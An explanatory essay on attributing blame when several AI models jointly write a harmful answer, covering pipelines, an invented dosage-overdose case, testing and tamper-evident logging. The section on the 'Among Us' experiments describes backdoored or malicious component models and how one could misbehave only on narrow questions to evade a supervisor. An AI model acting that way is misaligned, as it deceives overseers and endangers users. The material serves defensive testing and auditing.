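# Attributing responsibility for harmful text written by several AI models together

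## How several models come to write one response, and three meanings of responsibility

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. A single model writes many chatbot answers, but a company may also have one model draft the answer, another rewrite it and a third check it before the user reads anything. Those models may come from different companies. The result is a jointly generated text, a single response whose words or omissions are due to more than one model.

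When several models write a text together and it harms someone, an investigator has to find out which model wrote which words, whose mistake mattered, and who must answer for the damage. These are separate questions, and answering one may not help much with the others.

Companies accept this complication because combinations of models tend to perform better. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) tried twelve ways of combining models on twelve sets of test questions and measured an average gain of 11.5 points. GitHub's Copilot code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to software, also did better with two models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in a benchmark, at a budget of $3 per review, while the best setup with a single model caught 61.3% (Pogorelec, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers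 to the same code change*, 2026).

### The companies and the software between them

A component model is any model that takes part in producing a response, including a safety filter that writes no text. A model provider is the company that supplies a component model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the finished system to users. The orchestrator is the software that selects which model to call, gives it its input and determines what happens to its output.

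Computer, an agent product from the AI search company Perplexity, shows how these roles can be divided. Fortune (2026) reported in February that it drew on 19 models. Google's Gemini did deep research, xAI's Grok took lightweight tasks, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 handled wide searches and recall over long documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did both the coding and the orchestration, so an orchestrator can itself contain a component model. Perplexity is the deployer, and the other companies are model providers. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Fortune, "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." If he is right, a bad choice of model for a task is a defect in Perplexity's product, even when every model performs as its provider promised.

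A deployer often knows little about the parts it has bought. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a firm that builds a tool for finding signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The firm buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments, then sells the whole tool to hospitals. To meet its legal duties, a hospital may need information from companies further up the chain. It also needs a way to report a problem to whichever supplier can fix it.

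### The forms of joint generation

The simplest arrangement is routing, in which the orchestrator sends each request to one of several models. Microsoft 365 Copilot can choose between Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in this way, according to *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* by the technology blogger rquickenden (2026). One model then writes the whole answer, and its authorship is clear if somebody recorded the choice. The deployer's settings are a poor substitute for that record because identical settings can yield text by different models on different days. For example, GitHub's Copilot can switch to another eligible model when the preferred one is unavailable, according to *Copilot code review* (GitHub, 2026). An orchestrator can also route parts of a request to different models, as Perplexity's does. Each part of the answer then has one author, unless another model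 edits the parts to fit together.

In other systems, one model drafts and another rewrites. Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a mode called Critique that works this way. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a GPT model from OpenAI writes a report, then Anthropic's Claude revises it to strengthen its structure and completeness. Critique is part of an early-access programme, where it runs by default once the customer's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. The administrator's setting therefore determines whether one or two models work on the report.

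For anyone tracing a harmful sentence, Claude's second pass makes it a second author, even though Microsoft didn't intend this. On Microsoft's product blog, gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, described a review that strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". But the same post describes the reviewer generating "an enhanced report", and Microsoft's test results suggest that the enhancement is substantial. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Critique beat the single-model version of Researcher by 3.33 points on breadth and depth of analysis, by 3.04 on presentation and by 2.58 on factual accuracy. The scores could not have changed unless the text had changed too.

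An investigator who has both the draft and the final version can attribute words that appear only in the final version to the rewriting model. Words that appear in both are less clear, because a rewriting model usually generates the whole text again, including sentences it leaves unchanged. The sensible convention is to credit a copied word to the model that first produced it. Paraphrase is harder to attribute, because the drafting model supplied the claim and the rewriting model supplied the wording. Deleted text doesn't appear in the final version, so an investigator without the draft may never learn that anything was removed.

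A deployer can also put one question to several models at once and have another model merge the answers. How easily the result can be attributed to individual models depends on what the user receives. In Researcher's Council mode, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report, and a judge model adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Microsoft keeps both full reports, so each has one author, and only the summary mixes the judge's words with claims from the reports. In Copilot's "Balanced" code reviews, three models review the change and another combines their findings into one review. A sentence in that review may state something two models found independently, in words neither used. Attributing the sentence to the combining model, which did write it, is misleading because the finding came from the other two.

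Debate between models makes responsibility even harder to attribute. Feng and colleagues include methods in which several models exchange texts before the system produces its final answer. A model can change the final answer with an argument that never appears in it.

Models can also write a response together word by word, for example by averaging their predictions. Suppose model A gives "eight" a probability of 0.6 of being the next word, and model B gives it 0.2. With equal weights, the system gives "eight" a probability of 0.4, of which A supplied 0.3 and B 0.1. One can say that A contributed three quarters of the probability, but neither model wrote the word.

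A more common method, speculative decoding, exists to save time. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and a large, slow model checks them all in a single pass. Call the small model's probability for a token *q* and the large model's *p*. The system accepts the proposed token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated higher than the small one did, in proportion to the difference. The chance that a given token ends up in the text is then

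min(*p*, *q*) + (*p* − min(*p*, *q*)) = *p*.

Here min(*p*, *q*) is the chance that the small model proposes the token and the proposal is accepted, and the remainder is the chance that the token is added as a replacement. Together they equal exactly the large model's probability for the token. For example, a small model might give "four" and "eight" probabilities of 0.5 each, while the large model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A proposed "four" is always accepted, but a proposed "eight" is accepted one time in five and otherwise replaced with "four". "Eight" therefore appears in 10% of answers, as it would if the large model had worked alone.

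The large model is the author in every sense that matters for blame, even though the small model may have proposed most of the tokens in the final text and a log could identify each one. Replacing the small model with another would change the system's speed but not its error rate. This depends on the strict acceptance rule, because the looser rules some engineers use for extra speed let the small model's preferences affect the text. The two models usually come from one provider, since the method needs the probabilities of both and companies seldom give outsiders full access to them.

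A filter can pass a text, block it or remove part of it, but it adds no words, so whatever remains has the same authors as before. Copilot's code review is a documented example of filtering, although it removes weak findings rather than dangerous content. In its "Lite" setting, four reviewers work independently, and Copilot publishes a comment only when enough of them flag the same issue. Pogorelec notes that a bug spotted by only one reviewer can fall below the threshold. In that case, a voting rule that GitHub chose excludes the finding because the other reviewers didn't flag it, and no model deletes anything.

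At the more expensive settings, an additional AI reviewer does the checking. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. If the checking model had misread that file, the programmer would have received a review with no sign of the warning.

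### An invented case: the wrong dosage

The following case, including the company and the medicines, is invented. A pharmacy company offers an app that answers questions about medicines. The company is the deployer, and its own software is the orchestrator. A patient who already takes another medicine asks how many tablets of a painkiller an adult may take in a day. The correct limit is four.

The app calls a drafting model from vendor X, which writes: "Adults may take up to eight tablets a day. Ask a pharmacist first if you take other medicines." A rewriting model from vendor Y cuts the draft to its first sentence. A safety filter from vendor Z approves the shortened text. The patient reads it, takes eight tablets, and overdoses.

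### Authorship, causation and accountability

"Who is responsible?" can mean three things here. Authorship concerns which model produced the words. Causation concerns who would have prevented the harm by acting differently. Accountability concerns who must explain what happened, repair it or pay for it.

Authorship is easy to settle. All nine words that reached the patient are X's. Y added none, and neither did Z.

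Causation covers more of the chain. The patient would have read the correct limit if X had written "four", and no number at all if Z had blocked the answer. Y's part is less certain. Y deleted a true and useful sentence, and the patient, who does take another medicine, might have followed its advice and heard the right limit from a pharmacist, or might have ignored it. For a patient who takes no other medicines, the draft was just as dangerous before Y edited it. Formal tests for such what-ifs are useful in cases like this one, where several parties could each have stopped the harm.

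The pharmacy company also played a causal role, though it supplied no model. Its software could have compared the number in the answer with the limit on the medicine's label. The company also gave Y its instructions. If those instructions required Y to cut every answer to one sentence, the company's settings contributed at least as much as Y's model to the loss of the warning.

The model that writes most of a response may not be the one that causes the harm. Suppose Y had rewritten the draft as "The daily maximum for an adult is eight tablets." Most of the words would now be Y's, but the false number would still have come from X, and the patient would have suffered the same overdose. An investigator using a method that identifies authors perfectly would therefore pick the wrong company.

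Accountability does not follow automatically from either. A model cannot apologise, compensate anyone or promise to do better, so the accountable party has to be a person or an organisation, possibly one that wrote none of the text. More than one party may be accountable. The pharmacy company can withdraw the answer within the hour, but only X can correct the drafting model, and the duty to pay compensation depends on the law and on the contracts between the companies.

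Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a record of who contributed what is evidence for decisions about accountability but cannot settle them, because they depend on the obligations of the setting. Ye's cases concern people who work with AI. In one, a scientist submits a model's criticisms of a colleague's paper without being able to defend them. Detecting the model's involvement would not show which parts of the review the scientist had delegated, or whether the scientist could defend those parts. This is a position paper with two illustrations and no measurements, but its argument also applies to the pharmacy app, if anything more strongly. The scientist could at least have read the criticisms and adopted them, whereas nobody at any of the four companies read the sentence about eight tablets before the patient did.

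Ye proposes a checkpoint, where a person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. An app that replies in seconds cannot have a pharmacist check every answer, but a pharmacist could approve its table of maximum doses, and the app could refuse to state any number that is not in the table. The pharmacist would then be responsible for the judgment that matters most.

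The difficulty is older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to find any one of them who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, because software is also made by many people and often by several companies. Good records can solve part of the problem by showing who did what. But in the pharmacy case, every fact about the three models is known, and each company still has a defense. X can point out that its draft told the patient to ask a pharmacist. Y introduced no false statement. Z may have sold a filter for abusive content and never offered to check doses, and the pharmacy company wrote none of the text.

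Blame in such cases tends to fall on whoever is closest to the injury. Ye cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest human is held responsible even when that person had little control over the outcome. Something similar can happen to companies. Brown warns that a small business selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk in the systems it passes on. A small pharmacy company would be the first to hear from the injured patient, but it couldn't look inside X's model to find out where the number eight came from.

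## Testing the combination before release

The pharmacy company cannot look inside X's model, but it can test the finished app by asking it questions before any patient does. The vendors' own tests cannot replace this, because each of the three models could pass a test of its own job and the app would still tell a patient to take eight tablets.

The company also can't find the combined error rate by multiplying the vendors' error rates. Suppose X's model states a wrong dose in one answer in 100, and Z offers a dosage filter that misses one wrong dose in 20. Multiplying gives one harmful answer in 2,000, but that figure is right only if the filter catches X's mistakes as often as it caught the mistakes in Z's test. If X's model tends to make the kind of mistake that the filter misses, the true rate is close to one in 100.

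### What can go wrong between the models

An error can pass from model to model and look more credible at each step. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), one model reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next model calculates "an 8.3% YoY increase" from it, and a third writes of "significant cost headwinds". A reviewing model, which has no source documents, approves the result. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in a four-step system of this kind. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the correct figures, detected 72.0% of them after the first step but only 50.9% in the final reports. One small model filled all four roles, so the experiment measures the effect of repeated rewriting, not of combining models from different vendors.

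Caveats get lost at handovers too. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report names a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause. In their tests on sentences from such reports, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku made the text more certain in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, studied work close to Y's, including rewriting clinical notes for patients. Without suitable instructions, models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and telling them to keep it did not fully solve the problem. Restrictions can weaken in the same way. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a restriction always survived when it reached the next model directly, but in only 65.8% of cases when the handover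 put a deadline ahead of it.

Harmless parts can be harmful together. Suppose a patient with a cold and a headache asks the app what to take, and the orchestrator splits the question between two models. One writes, "For the headache, take four painkiller tablets a day." The other writes, "For the cold, take one sachet of cold remedy every six hours." Each dose follows the product's label. But if the two products share an active ingredient, a patient who follows both instructions takes too much of it.

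*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together, because the result needs one ability from each. Spera grants that the underlying mathematics is old. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, the question is computable but intractable in general. These proofs rule out a general certificate of safety, but a tester can still measure how often a particular app fails.

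A filter may work well on one model's prose and badly on another's. Z's filter might stop "Maximum dose: 8 tablets a day" but approve "Grandmother took her eight tablets a day and never felt better." In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model restyle a set of answers, and human annotators confirmed that the harmful ones were still harmful. One safety model, from the HarmBench project, missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original wording and 36% when they read like stories. Another, LLaMA Guard 3, missed 4% of the originals and 2% of the story-like versions, so not every filter has this weakness. These figures are rough because the set had only 50 harmful answers.

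A safety filter's verdict can also depend on the text it reads alongside an answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding harmless reference documents to that text reversed filters' verdicts on the same answer in 8.4% of cases on average. The effect varied with the model that wrote the answer, which is a reason to test Z's filter on Y's text in particular.

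A vendor can also change a model without telling its customers. Suppose X's model used to write "Maximum 4 tablets" and, after an update, writes "Maximum four tablets". The new sentence is just as true, but if the pharmacy company's software looks for digits to compare with the label, it no longer finds any, and a later wrong dose gets through. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reviews research in which newer model versions did better on average but worse on particular tasks.

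Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the connections through which customers use a model) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes. When asked about changes to their models, two providers replied that they could not share details. In other cases, the customer has agreed to updates in advance. Google Cloud, for example, offers an "auto-updated alias", a model name that always leads to the latest stable version of Gemini. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in a company's compliance documents may then differ from the one its customers use.

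### One compromised component: the *Among Us* experiments

The failures so far need no bad intent, but an outside supplier or an intruder may also have tampered with the supplier's model. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One person bakes 30 cookies, another bakes 60, and together they eat 10. The ordinary system answers that 80 are left. With a tampered model, the system subtracts 10 from each person's share and answers 70, in the same step-by-step style.

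The researchers made malicious models in four ways. They instructed a model to behave badly, fine-tuned it on wrong or unsafe answers, trained it by reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed to favour bad answers, or steered it by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then added one malicious model to a pool of five ordinary ones, all built from the same seven-billion-parameter model.

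The pools combined models in four ways: routing, exchanging text (as in debate), jointly predicting the next token, and merging the models' weights into a single model. Ten datasets covered safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. Average performance fell by 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety.

Those averages combine very different results. Routing was affected most, because the malicious model writes the whole answer whenever the router picks it. In the worst case, a router's average score across the datasets fell by 34.99%, compared with at most 7.08% for systems that exchange text. Simple averaging of predictions showed no overall fall, because each model had only a small weight. One router's score on a set of school maths problems dropped from 73.8% to 26.0% with a steered model in the pool. Yet a debating system's score on the same problems rose from 65.3%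 to 72.6% when a model trained on reversed rewards joined it, so testing only that case would have made the malicious model look like an improvement.

Almost any test of the steered model on its own would have exposed it, because it got none of the maths problems right. A vendor that tested only maths would have found nothing wrong with the model trained on reversed rewards, which scored 34.8%, slightly more than the 33.1% of the model it came from. But on CocoNot, which tests whether models decline requests they should decline, it scored 4.0%, compared with 53.1% for the original model.

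Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage in routing and text-exchange systems. In some versions, an outside supervisor scored the models' first answers and disabled the lowest scorers. In others, the models voted on which of them looked suspicious, or the router switched to its second choice. These strategies recovered 95.31% of the initial performance on average, and the supervisors alone recovered 96.8%. Safety was harder to restore, with an average recovery of 89.2% on CocoNot and a worst case of about 75%.

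The researchers leave open the problem of how to fully resist malicious models. They did not test the repairs on systems that combine predictions or weights, and they note that a real attacker may adapt to the defence. For instance, a supplier trying to evade the supervisor could tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only on questions about one medicine. Its first answers to other questions would look normal, so the supervisor would have no reason to disable it. The researchers' follow-up test with five models from different families used only the maths problems. Performance fell in five of eight settings, so the danger extends beyond pools built from a single model, but it is unknown how far it extends to the large commercial models in products like Copilot.

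### Auditing the cascade

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that auditors usually test either a model by itself or a finished application as a black box. Testing the model alone leaves out whatever other companies add to it, while testing the application may reveal a harmful result without showing how the parts produced it. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits of the cascade, meaning the way one component's effects feed into the next along the supply chain. They add that control is as scattered as the components, and that typically no company can see the whole chain.

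The main example is an imagined mental health chatbot at a workplace. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside company's classifier labels this a crisis. Another model then writes a therapeutic reply, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report even though every component has arguably done its job.

The example illustrates the mechanism clearly, but nobody built or tested this chatbot. The paper's case study of language models, a short survey of existing audits, supports the claim that auditors tend to neglect interactions. But it includes no failure rates and cannot show that a cascade audit would find more problems than a thorough test of the finished application.

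Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, put GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in a chain where the first model plans, the second solves the problem and the third criticises the solution. On a set of programming questions, the chain scored 99.21% with the models in that order and 71.65% with the order reversed. Auditing each model separately would have given the same results for both chains.

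### A test procedure

For the pharmacy app, a tester would start by testing each component separately at its own job, using the kind of input it will receive in the app. The tester would check that X's drafts agree with the limits on the labels, then give Y's model correct drafts and check that it keeps the numbers and warnings. To test Z's filter, the tester would give it wrong doses written in Y's style, along with correct answers to measure how often it blocks those by mistake.

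The tester then runs the whole app with the settings planned for release and questions like those real patients ask, including patients who take other medicines. The tester saves the text at every handover, in the kind of record that the next section describes. If X writes "eight" and Z happens to block it, the final answer looks fine, but the saved draft is still evidence of a problem.

Waiting for X's model to make a rare mistake is slow, so the tester also plants mistakes.

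| Planted fault | Place | Result the tester wants |
|---|---|---|
| Change "four" to "eight" | X's draft | The app corrects or blocks the number |
| Delete the advice to ask a pharmacist | Y's output | The app restores the advice or blocks the answer |
| Retell a wrong dose as an anecdote | Z's input | The filter blocks it |
| Use a model instructed to give wrong doses | X's slot | The company's checks reject its answers |
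| Switch to another version of the model | Any slot | The company notices the change |

Singh and Pawar planted errors to find the best place for a check. A program that compared numbers with the source after every step left 16.2% of the errors in the final reports. The same program, run only at the end, left 58.4%, barely less than the 60.7% left with no check. This comparison overstates the advantage of early checks, because the end check could flag an error but not correct it. A pharmacy app could at least block the answer. Still, errors are easier to detect early. In a separate test, a similar program recognised 91.9% of the errors after the first step and 67.1% after the last.

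The format of the handover should be tested separately. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes 36 scenarios for studying what gets lost between agents, with handover formats that range from open-ended summaries to a single sentence of at most 25 words. If the pharmacy company wants Y to cut every answer to one sentence, it should first test how many warnings that removes.

Swapping one model at a time shows how much the result depends on each. In Barrak's programming test, an all-Gemini chain scored 99.21%. Replacing the first Gemini with Claude left the score unchanged, but replacing the last with GPT-4o lowered it to 71.65%. Barrak counts how often each step repairs a wrong answer and how often it harms a right one, and testers can use these counts to choose a model for each slot. The counts apply only to the system in which they were measured. With a more structured handover between models,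 the chain ending in GPT-4o scored 98.43%. Barrak ran only eight of the 27 possible arrangements, so other chains may behave differently.

After each vendor update, the tester repeats the whole-system and planted-fault tests and compares the results with the earlier ones question by question, since a better average can hide a new mistake about one medicine. To catch unannounced updates, the company can use the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which regularly requests a single token and watches for shifts in its probability. This costs an estimated 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on a standard knowledge test. The single-token method works only if the vendor reveals token probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change made the app more dangerous.

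### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs so many clean runs that an app with exactly that harm rate would get through them at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

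That is about 3,000 runs with no failure. If one harmful answer turns up, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same conclusion. Even a fairly good app, with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000, has a 78% chance of failing the 3,000-run test by producing at least one harmful answer. An app that passes could still have a harm rate just under 1 in 1,000. If it answers 10,000 questions a day, it could harm almost ten patients daily.

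Three slots with four candidate models each give 64 combinations, which take about 192,000 runs to test. If all 64 had a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about three would pass by luck. Updating one candidate affects the 16 combinations that contain it, and retesting those takes another 48,000 runs.

A company can reduce the number of test runs by releasing fewer combinations. With one main combination and one fallback, it needs about 6,000 runs, provided that its orchestrator never switches to any other combination.

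If it wants to keep all 64, it can test a selection. Software engineers have long used combinatorial interaction testing, which *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes as a way to find faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. Here, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of models from different slots, and testing them takes 48,000 runs. But each pair of drafting and rewriting models is then tested with only one of the four filters. If that filter blocks the answer about eight tablets, the final outputs don't show that the other three might let it through.

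Reusing text saves money while still testing every combination. Each drafting model answers 3,000 questions once, every rewriting model works on all of those drafts, and every filter checks all the rewrites. This takes 252,000 model calls instead of 576,000. But 16 combinations share each set of drafts, so a rare mistake that is missing from the set is missing from all 16 tests.

Planted faults can reduce the number of runs needed much further. Suppose X's model makes no dosage error in 368 runs, and the rest of the app stops all of 36 planted errors. The tester can then say, with 95% joint confidence, that X's model errs less than once in 100 answers and that fewer than one error in ten gets through. About 400 runs are therefore enough to show that the rate of harm from X's errors is below 1 in 1,000. This works only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, and the estimate leaves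 out any harm that begins after X's draft, such as a deleted warning.

Someone also has to grade the answers, and pharmacists can't easily grade 192,000 of them, so a company will be tempted to use another model. If that model misses half of the harmful answers at random, the tester needs about 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. Extra runs won't help if it misses the same harmful answers that Z's filter misses.

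## Recording which model wrote which words

If a patient overdoses after reading one of the app's answers, an investigator can't recreate that answer by asking the question again. The app may answer differently the next time, and a vendor may have replaced its model since. The pharmacy company therefore has to record how each answer was produced at the time the app gives it.

### One record for each model call

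The trace of the dosage answer contains three records, one for each call to a model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for such data so that one company's tools can read another's logs. The table compares what the pharmacy company should record with the fields listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. The example values are invented.

| What to record | Example | OpenTelemetry field |
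|---|---|---|
| Trace, call and parent identifiers | Answer 7041, call 1, started by the app | Standard identifiers for all software |
| Provider | Vendor X | `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| Model requested | x-medical-latest | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Model returned | x-medical-2026-10-14 | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, seed 12 | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.seed` and others |
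| Instructions | "Answer questions about medicines" | `gen_ai.system_instructions` |
| Input | The patient's question | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Output | X's two-sentence draft | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Start and end times | 14:03:07 to 14:03:09 | Standard timestamps |
| Filter score and cut-off | Z's risk score of 0.08, blocked above 0.50 | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, but none for the cut-off |
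| Text positions and edits | Characters 1–94 are new | None |
| Hash and signature | See below | None |

The model requested and the model returned need separate fields. An alias such as "x-medical-latest" doesn't show which version answered the patient.

The logging software fills in the provider's name from the information available to it, and OpenTelemetry warns that this name may differ from the actual provider. For instance, many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a log may name OpenAI as the provider of a model that another company runs.

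The missing field for the cut-off also matters, because an investigator can't tell why Z's score of 0.08 led to approval without knowing that the app blocks answers above 0.50. If the pharmacy company chose a cut-off that was too lenient, letting the answer through may be the company's mistake rather than Z's.

These conventions are still experimental. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they have the status "Development", and that they had no official release as of August 21. Some names have already changed. For example, the provider field used to be `gen_ai.system`, so an investigator who searches old logs for the new name will find nothing. The company should therefore note in each record which version of the conventions that record follows.

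A company can also follow the conventions without saving any of the words. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording the full input and output optional. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any tool that captures prompts and answers to let users switch this off, partly because the prompts and answers may contain personal data. With capture off, the pharmacy company's log would show when each model ran and how many tokens it produced, but not that X wrote "eight".

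### Following words through the edits

Even complete inputs and outputs leave the investigator to work out what happened to each word. The orchestrator can do this automatically while it handles the text. (OpenTelemetry uses "span" for one timed operation, such as a model call. Here it always means a stretch of text.)

When X's draft arrives, the orchestrator assigns all its spans to the call that produced them. When Y's version arrives, the orchestrator compares it with the draft using a standard program, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order. The orchestrator logs those words as copies, with their original author, and the other words in Y's version as Y's insertions. It logs words missing from Y's version as deletions, with their text, their author and the call that removed them.

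For the dosage answer, the edit log looks like this:

| Call | Operation | Characters before | Characters after | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, X drafts | Insert | – | 1–42 | Adults may take up to eight tablets a day. | X |
| 1, X drafts | Insert | – | 43–94 | Ask a pharmacist first if you take other medicines. | X |
| 2, Y rewrites | Copy | 1–42 | 1–42 | Adults may take up to eight tablets a day. | X |
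| 2, Y rewrites | Delete | 43–94 | – | Ask a pharmacist first if you take other medicines. | X |
| 3, Z filters | Copy | 1–42 | 1–42 | Adults may take up to eight tablets a day. | X |

Character 43 is the space between the sentences. The patient received 42 characters, all written by X, with the wrong number at characters 23 to 27. Nothing in those characters suggests that a warning once followed them. Only the edit log has an entry for the warning's removal, which the investigator can follow to call 2 and to the instructions the pharmacy company gave Y.

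Comparing words works less well when a model paraphrases. In the earlier variant where Y writes "The daily maximum for an adult is eight tablets", the comparison finds "eight tablets" in both versions and correctly credits characters 35 to 47 to X. But if Y wrote "8 tablets", the program would treat the "8" as Y's insertion. The company can add a link from "8" back to "eight" in the draft, but some program or person has to infer that link, so the log should mark it as an inference.

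A similar problem arises when Y moves a sentence, because a simple comparison records the move as a deletion and an insertion. When a model merges several texts, as in Copilot's "Balanced" reviews, one sentence may need links to two or three earlier ones. If models average their predictions word by word, the company would have to log each model's probabilities instead.

The orchestrator must also log changes made by ordinary software. If the company's code cuts answers off at 300 characters, an incomplete log could make that cut look like Y's deletion. The orchestrator can catch such gaps by rebuilding the final text from the edit log and comparing it with the text it sends to the patient. Any difference means that something changed the text without being logged. All the software must count characters the same way, since an accented letter can count as one character in one program and two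 in another.

### Making later changes visible

After an overdose, the pharmacy company holds the main evidence, the log, and has an interest in what it contains. If the company had told Y to cut every answer to one sentence, deleting that instruction from the log would make it look as if Y had dropped the warning without being told to shorten its answers.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a log designed to expose such changes. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, its hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and it should be practically impossible to find two texts with the same one. Each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it. For the three calls, with H as the hash function:

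*h*₁ = H(record 1 + "GENESIS")

*h*₂ = H(record 2 + *h*₁)

*h*₃ = H(record 3 + *h*₂)

The first record has no earlier hash, so the fixed word "GENESIS" takes its place. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash in order and compares it with the stored one. If someone deleted the instruction from record 2, the recalculated hash will not match *h*₂. If they also replaced *h*₂, the mismatch appears at *h*₃.

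However, a company that controls the whole log can quickly recalculate *h*₂, *h*₃ and everything after them. It can also remove the newest records, because the shorter chain is still valid. The company therefore needs to regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside who keeps a copy. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an external timestamping service or, for several companies, a shared log run by a neutral party.

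They also suggest digital signatures. X's server would calculate a hash of the request, the output, the model version and the time, then sign the hash with a private key. The pharmacy company would store the signature with the record. Anyone could check it with X's public key, but only someone with the private key could produce a valid signature for a different output. The signature has to come from X, because if the pharmacy company signs its own log, the signature proves who wrote the log but not that X's model produced the text in it.

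The next table assumes that the outside copy was made after the company wrote the records in question and before anyone changed them. It also assumes that the auditor expects X's signature on every output from X.

| Change or false entry | Hash chain alone | With an outside copy and X's signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old record | Detected | Detected |
| The company edits a record and recalculates all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
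| The company removes the newest records | Missed | Detected |
| The company invents an output and attributes it to X | Missed | Detected |
| The company never records a call | Missed | Missed |
| X signs a record with the wrong model version | Missed | Missed |

Signatures and hashes protect a record only after it is written, so an entry that was false from the start passes every check. A second company's records can help with the last two rows. For example, X's bill might list a call that is missing from the pharmacy company's log. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

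Their log also records people's decisions, such as approving a model or waiving a rule, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. In the pharmacy case, such an entry would show who approved the one-sentence instruction and whether anyone had tested it. The researchers built a small Python library to show that the design is feasible, but they leave to later research how auditors use such logs and whether the logs change anyone's behaviour.

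### What the other companies don't show

The pharmacy company can record only what it sends to and receives from each vendor. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers often withhold it or supply only a summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only what a user sees and have no control over internal logging. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so the pharmacy company's log might show that X's model used 900 tokens on reasoning, but not whether it considered "four" and rejected it.

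An intermediary between the pharmacy company and the vendor makes the record even less reliable. Some companies buy access to models through relays, also called gateways, which offer many vendors' models through one connection and are sometimes cheaper. The relay can read and change everything that passes through it, including the field that names the returned model. A log that is complete and correctly signed by the pharmacy company can therefore still be wrong about which model wrote the draft.

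A relay can also change the text. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists truncating long prompts and answers among the things gateways may do. If a relay cut off the end of X's draft, the advice that the patient ask a pharmacist might never reach Y's model.

"Shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models, can give much less accurate medical answers than official connections. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It scored 83.82% through the official connection and about 37% through the three shadow APIs tested. Of 24 connections to various models, 45.83% failed a test that compares a model's answers with known patterns. Failing this test suggests that a service substituted another model but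 does not prove it.

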